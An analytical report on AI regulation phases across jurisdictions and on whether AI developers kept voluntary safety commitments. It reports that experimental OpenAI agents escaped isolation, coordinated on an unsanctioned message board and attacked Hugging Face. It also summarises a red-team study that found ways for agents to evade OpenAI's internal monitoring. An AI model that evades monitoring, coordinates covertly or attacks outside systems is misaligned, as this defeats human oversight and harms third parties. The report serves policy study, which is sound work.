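A phase begins when several of its signs appear together and persist, so one alarming poll isn't enough. Lawsuits alone are weak evidence because anyone can bring one under an old law at any stage. They are stronger evidence when a government brings them or a court makes a company change its conduct.

Penna and Geels caution that counts of newspaper articles miss changes in how people interpret an issue. This is a serious problem for AI, because a 2016 article on "AI" was as likely to be about self-driving cars as about a loss of human control. Any turning point dated to 2026 is also provisional, since turning points are clear only in hindsight.

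### The United States up to 2025

The early response to advanced AI fits phase 1. Researchers and writers were the first to worry. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. The founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, signed it. Over the next few years, the White House published reports and Congress created an advisory commission on AI and national security, but neither put duties on developers. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 37% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

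After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States passed through phase 2 and entered phase 3 within about six months. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised another letter, this time asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license such models. By August, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI had reached 52%. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was binding but easy to obey, so it brought the country only to the edge of phase 4.

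President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In May, the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee then made compliance with the ban a condition of federal broadband funding, amid concerns that the House version broke Senate rules on budget bills, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation.

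Several states had reached phase 4 while the federal government was retreating. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Later state bills put less weight on liability and more on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. They would require large developers to publish protocols explaining how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models. California enacted its version in September 2025, and New York followed in December. *US Federal*, an analysis of a later bill in Congress by the law firm DLA Piper, counts three state laws on frontier developers.

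### An attack, a lawsuit and three bills

Pressure on Washington returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what they said and did after the announcement.

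In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that can carry out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 700 of them found a way to communicate and coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the hack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board.

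Campaigners quickly used the attack to argue for a law. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts, and asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House that summer but none had reached the floor. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

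California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). The case shows that a state government is willing to seek penalties against a developer without waiting for Congress, but it doesn't show that AI law has matured, because the state is relying on general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices.

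The July attack looks like the kind of trigger event that life-cycle models describe, but it can't have started the shift in Washington, which was visible by the spring. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Part of the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) dates to July 23.

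By early December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they leave to the developer:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
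- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations but requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

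The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. This could stop a company from fully automating its AI research. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the law passed, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

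Pre-emption disappeared between June and December, which is the clearest sign that companies face more pressure. The July attack probably contributed, and the November elections may have too, since Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again. Senior politicians are now negotiating over rules with real costs, which puts the federal government on the border between phases 3 and 4.

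### How much did public opinion change?

Public opinion hardly moved in 2026. In June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In late September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, 64% told another pollster much the same (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only Pew's poll offered "not sure" as an answer, but a large jump in concern would probably have shown up anyway. Concern had risen sharply between 2021 and 2023.

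These questions measure whether people worry about AI, not how much they care or whether the issue affects their vote, so worry may have become more intense without becoming more common. In the September poll, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, because 39% of adults trusted neither to handle it well, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

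About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. This partly matches the agreement among voters that Bonardi and Keim call wide salience. But people who want AI kept under human control could still disagree over whether to license models, audit them or slow their development. Developers can therefore still influence which remedy the public comes to associate with human control.

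### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU began work on an AI law before most Europeans had used a chatbot. The European Commission appointed an expert group in 2018, consulted on possible rules in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models as well, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS.

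The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. It lets the Commission fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The EU has therefore been in phase 4 since 2024. The struggle over implementation that the model predicts has also begun. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses after companies and some governments complained about the burden.

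The United Kingdom has given AI a lot of high-level attention without passing a law on frontier models. It hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 said it would legislate on the most powerful models but did not introduce a bill. In February 2025, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

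On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI will do good. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

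According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A compact without binding rules would be a phase 2 response, but phase 3 is the better overall description because British parliamentary committees have been holding phase 3 inquiries for years and a prime minister is now deeply involved. A separate cyber security bill would impose duties on data centres and providers of essential services, but would not regulate how developers train their models.

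China is hard to place because the model relies on independent campaigners and open elections to put pressure on government. The central government's 2017 plan for developing AI included a timetable for laws and ethical rules. Binding rules followed on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic images and video in January 2023, and on public generative AI services that August. Some providers must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. By the legal signs alone, China reached phase 4 before the United States, but mainly over content and social stability. It is further back on loss of human control, which official guidance named as a risk in 2024 without binding companies.

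| Jurisdiction | End of 2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Phase 1 | Phases 2 and 3, then the edge of 4 | Back to phase 3 | Border of phases 3 and 4 |
| Leading US states | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 4 |
| European Union | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 4, with delays proposed | Phase 4 |
| United Kingdom | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 3, with less emphasis on safety | Phase 3, with the prime minister involved |
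| China | Phase 4 for content | Phase 4 for content, phase 2 for loss of control | Much the same | Much the same |

### Five issues under one name

The table covers rules on advanced models, but AI regulation also involves several other disputes, each with its own critics and remedies, and no single date fits them all. In the United States, catastrophic risk is on the border of phases 3 and 4 nationally, while child safety has gone further. Parents have been suing chatbot companies over their children's suicides since 2024. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The Great American AI Act, which threatened state laws on frontier developers, would have left state rules on companion chatbots alone, according to DLA Piper.

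Copyright appears to have skipped the model's earlier phases and started in phase 4, the last, because a law was already in force. Artists and Getty Images sued the image generator company Stability AI in early 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI that December. The two sides disagree about whether an old law covers a new activity, as cryptocurrency companies and their regulator did. Developers have faced legal costs from the start, and some have paid for licences, including OpenAI in a 2024 deal with the publisher News Corp.

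Worry about jobs is widespread but has led to little legislation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll in which seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In May, a majority told CBS News that AI would take jobs away. Two senators introduced a bill in November 2025 to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. The bill is an early phase 3 measure, since it would collect evidence without protecting jobs.

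Data centres became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. The dispute over them has reached phase 4 where local officials have rejected projects, because a rejection does companies real harm even without a national law. Companies have responded with promises, as expected in phase 3 of the model. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres.

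These issues can also affect each other. Penna and Geels found that climate policy for cars interacted with local air pollution, energy security and the financial crisis, some of which increased the pressure on carmakers and some of which reduced it. A voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may support a candidate who also wants to license frontier models. A developer may make concessions on child safety while resisting liability for catastrophes, so its conduct on one issue is weak evidence of its attitude to another.

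### Why did developers raise the alarm themselves?

AI fits the DILC model worst in phase 1, because the people who built the leading AI companies publicised the danger, whereas the model predicts that companies will ignore a new danger or play it down. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. Developers' chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement.

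AI developers have continued to call for restraint now that they have far more to lose. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on September 12, 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December.

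Developers weren't strictly the first to warn of the danger, since academics had been writing about it for decades. The industry also disagreed about it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2023, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the September call for a slowdown divided the technology industry again. This disagreement is a second misfit with the model, in which companies present a united front while public concern is rising.

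One defence of the model is that it only describes established companies protecting an existing product. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2015, much like the university scientists who paused genetic engineering before Asilomar. But this defence can't explain why developers kept warning after they had built large businesses. There are three common explanations, and more than one may apply to the same company.

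The simplest explanation for the founders' warnings is that they meant them. If so, their private statements should match their public ones, and they should keep giving warnings even when doing so hurts them. Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI provide some evidence. In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and suggested that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. This email is consistent with Altman's public warning, whereas the tobacco companies' private files contradicted their public reassurances. It also shows that sincere fear of AI could be a reason to build it rather than hold back.

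Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing, since saying that a product could threaten humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect them to cluster around product launches, dwell on distant dangers and leave out the company's own failures. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, for instance, could both alarm officials and impress customers. But warnings hurt a company when they frighten the public into demanding regulation, and they can now be used against it in court. California cites OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as part of its case that the company misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI still joined the December call for limits two weeks after the state sued, which would be odd if it cared only about publicity.

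The remaining possibility is early positioning, in which a company warns about a danger so that officials will turn to it for the remedy. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement, and told MPs that "even they are becoming worried". The companies have evidently kept their access to governments while warning them, but any sensible government would consult the people who build the models, so access alone doesn't reveal a motive. A better test of any company that asks for regulation is how much the rules it supports would burden it.

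Disclosure is another useful test because a company can sincerely warn about AI in general while playing down faults in its own models. California says that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control, then answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Liam Byrne, a British MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A court has yet to test California's claims, and there can be good reasons to redact a security report. But denying faults in one's own products fits the DILC model much better than the public warnings do.

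Sincere belief best explains the earliest warnings, because they came before there was a product to advertise or a bill to influence. Marketing and positioning may explain more about the timing and wording of later warnings. Either way, phase 1 of the model needs an exception for companies whose founders set out to deal with the danger themselves.

### A path that doubles back

No jurisdiction has followed the normal path closely. The EU came nearest, but it proposed a law before there was much of a public movement and so largely skipped phase 2. American federal policy moved from phase 1 to the edge of phase 4 in under a year, retreated in 2025 and returned to much the same place by late 2026. Britain moved in the same directions but in smaller steps.

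The main change in 2025 was in who held office. Half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI, so the retreat from regulation doesn't fit the usual explanation, described by Downs, that the public loses interest. Kingdon's account fits better because it treats political events as a separate stream. Campaigners blocked in Washington then won laws in California and New York instead, which is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's account of how campaigners move to more favourable venues.

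The retreat was also incomplete. Even after the political shift, CSIS found signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. California's law made this a legal duty, and attempts in Congress to override it failed. This resembles the lasting rise in government activity that Peters and Hogwood found in several older policy areas.

In 2025, federal pressure on developers fell sharply while public worry stayed about the same. If companies weakened their voluntary commitments that year, they were probably responding to officials more than to the public. The history of older industries rarely allows this kind of test.

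## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments, and did these improve safety?

By January 2025, when federal pressure on AI developers eased, the leading companies had made two sets of joint promises to governments, and several had published their own safety frameworks. They made another joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026, after the pressure returned.

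To judge these promises, we have to ask separately whether a company kept its promise, whether it did anything it would not have done otherwise, and whether that change prevented harm. A company that promises only what it already does can keep its word without changing anything. Companies can also change their practices without having promised to.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise the text in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies said they would:

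- have staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking (a practice called red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need in order to copy one;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-made sound and pictures, for example with watermarks;
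- publish what their models can and can't do, along with the results of safety tests;
- research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could therefore have signed without taking on any duties for its new models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

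In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, when officials last added names to the list.

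The Seoul commitments went further than the 2023 ones by specifying when a company should stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a set threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds and had to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate".

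### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether companies had done what they promised in 2023. The commitments were too general to check directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the original wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company has security practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits which staff can access them.

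With 16 companies, this produced 480 company-indicator pairs. For each pair, the researchers counted only evidence the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored every pair and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Adobe, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 37%, but its averages work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

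The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect differences that existed before the companies signed. In the chemical industry, by contrast, the companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than the rest.

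Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and pictures, with an average of 92%. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate either, so they met the commitment automatically, but the other eight averaged 84%. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise even without a commitment.

The 16 companies did worst on guarding model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Their next-lowest average was 34%, for offering rewards for reporting flaws, and half of them scored zero. This is surprising because a reward can attract reports only if outsiders know about it.

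All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. They were also the only companies with evidence of red-teaming for every danger on the list. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

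A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have guarded its model weights well and said nothing about it. It might have had a good reason, since details of a security system can help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three weight-security questions, so complete silence wasn't necessary.

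A high score also doesn't prove that a company kept its word. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point on protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Some promises were also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had broken them. For instance, companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy, but nobody can say how much progress would be enough.

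OpenAI's later record shows that a count of public documents can miss how a company handles safety internally. In July 2026, its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored staff concerns about model security months earlier, and that executives had called for faster testing. The scoring study ended 18 months before the attack, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's score.

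The study also did not compare companies' conduct before and after they signed, so it provides some evidence that companies kept promises but little evidence about whether the promises changed what they did.

### Who published a safety framework, and what the frameworks contain

The central Seoul promise is easier to check because a company has either published a framework or hasn't. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. The test was strict, since a company failed if it missed any component.

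Twelve of the 20 signatories eventually published frameworks. The largest American developers have all published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including all three Chinese ones: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices.

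The frameworks themselves are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria, using standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

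The table compares these results with the scores for the 2023 commitments. The percentages measure different things. The first column shows the share of indicators a company could support with public evidence, and the second shows how close its framework came to a demanding standard.

| Company | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Signed the 2026 Accord |
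|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Yes |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | No |

Companies had promised in Seoul to say which risks they would find intolerable, but none scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity. Almost none had a process for finding dangers not already on their lists. Most said only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and it was often unclear who could make or veto the decision.

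A framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better without new science, at least on governance. Banks and nuclear operators have used risk officers, internal auditors and board committees for decades. Methods for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe may not exist yet, so low scores on risk analysis are easier to excuse.

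The assessors' organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop the standard and contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings depend heavily on what an assessor counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific threats, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Like the study of the 2023 commitments, the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scores what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

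### How companies revised their frameworks

Companies wrote these frameworks themselves, so they can also rewrite them. Several did so in 2025, while federal pressure was low.

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change and remain more careful than the rival. In May, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

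xAI's changes were larger. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, had neither. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI also released the model without the published evaluation results it had promised. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had weakened parts of its framework too.

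A revision that removes a promise can still be an improvement, because the original threshold may have been badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues therefore object more to companies' failure to explain their revisions than to the revisions themselves. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company revised a promise because it had learned something or because the promise was inconvenient.

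Anthropic explained its largest revision. Its policy had included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

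Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not provide the security its highest levels called for.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable, but saw it as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also warned that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

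Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, since one company's pause does little if its rivals carry on. But the promise to pause was supposed to matter when Anthropic had competitors, because a company with no close rivals gives up little by making such a promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. Outsiders who relied on the promise could not enforce it, so it lacked the binding force that makes restraint valuable in the economic model.

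California's law may also have given companies a reason to promise less. The state can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Cautious lawyers will prefer vague commitments if the penalty depends on what the company wrote. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, two months before it loosened its voluntary policy.

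This record only partly fits the idea that companies relax their promises when officials stop pressing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI loosened theirs in 2025. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks that February, because they had promised in Seoul to do so before the Paris summit.

### The White House Accord

The Accord asks companies to build four layers of control around frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

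- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the staff and auditors involved.

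Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that "Super Intelligence" in the Accord's name is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and that existing legal definitions have not changed. The Accord is therefore not limited to some future technology. Its controls apply during training as well as after release, which improves on the Seoul text. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack.

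The signatories set no dates until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists two commitments besides the year-end deadline for internal teams and auditors and the January deadline for minimum standards. Each company will announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by December 31. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, said each "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had finished examining anything.

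Even so, some signatories would have to do things they had never publicly promised in order to keep the Accord. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, none of the six scored above 25% on internal audit, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% on external audit because they mentioned outside experts without committing to an audit. Among the signatories, only OpenAI had given a board committee clear powers over safety. The Accord therefore requires less change from OpenAI and Anthropic than from the others, unless the others already had arrangements they had not described.

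The kind of audit will matter more than when it happens. Anthropic had already committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Certification of that kind made no measurable difference in the chemical industry. An auditor could instead test AI controls by trying to get a misbehaving model past them.

The Accord repeats some weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises be precise, fit each company's role and be publicly verifiable, perhaps through a report six months later. The Accord's requirements are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies that mainly build models. Auditors report to each company's own board, and none of the Accord's four layers requires companies to publish what the auditors find.

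Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, divides accountability into three parts: others can observe what a company does, some body can require the company to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The Accord may provide the first two inside each company, but it provides no consequences from outside, because, as Duball notes, nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Rost calls voluntary commitments by AI laboratories the weakest in institutional design of the six arrangements he compares, which include the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. He includes them because they are the main form of governance that applies in practice to the most capable models.

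Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

The companies also take part in a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. It resulted from an executive order of June 2, 2026, and its text was still confidential on September 9, when advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the text stays secret, the public can't know what the companies have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

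### Did companies change what they did?

Developers have sometimes acted on their safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards its policy required for models that could help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it couldn't rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web.

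In both cases the company kept a promise, and the promise probably changed what the company did. Filters that look for dangerous requests use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so a company has commercial reasons not to add them. The companies had also written down in advance what would trigger the safeguards, which made it harder to ignore the test results. But they chose the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results themselves, and they might have added filters without the promise to protect their reputations.

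A company may also restrict a model when no promise requires it. In April 2026, two months after removing its pause commitment, Anthropic limited access to Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports test results, that its scaling policy had not required this decision. Loosening a promise therefore doesn't always lead to less careful conduct, but it leaves outsiders with no commitment to cite if the company decides differently next time.

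The best documented change is OpenAI's use of an automated system to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access to this system and spent three weeks trying to find gaps in it. METR published the results in October 2026 as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes the system as it stood on July 21.

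The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This was a serious gap because a model can learn bad behavior in training and act on it before anyone has approved the model for use.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from within evaluations, which the new monitoring covers.

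This is stronger evidence than a published policy because outsiders with access recorded what the company was failing to do. Self-regulation deserves some of the credit because OpenAI gave them that access. But the review may not have caused the change. OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure and could expect lawsuits and new legislation, so it might have expanded its monitoring anyway. The claim that OpenAI has closed the gap also comes from the company, not from the outsiders who documented it.

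Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some performance for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

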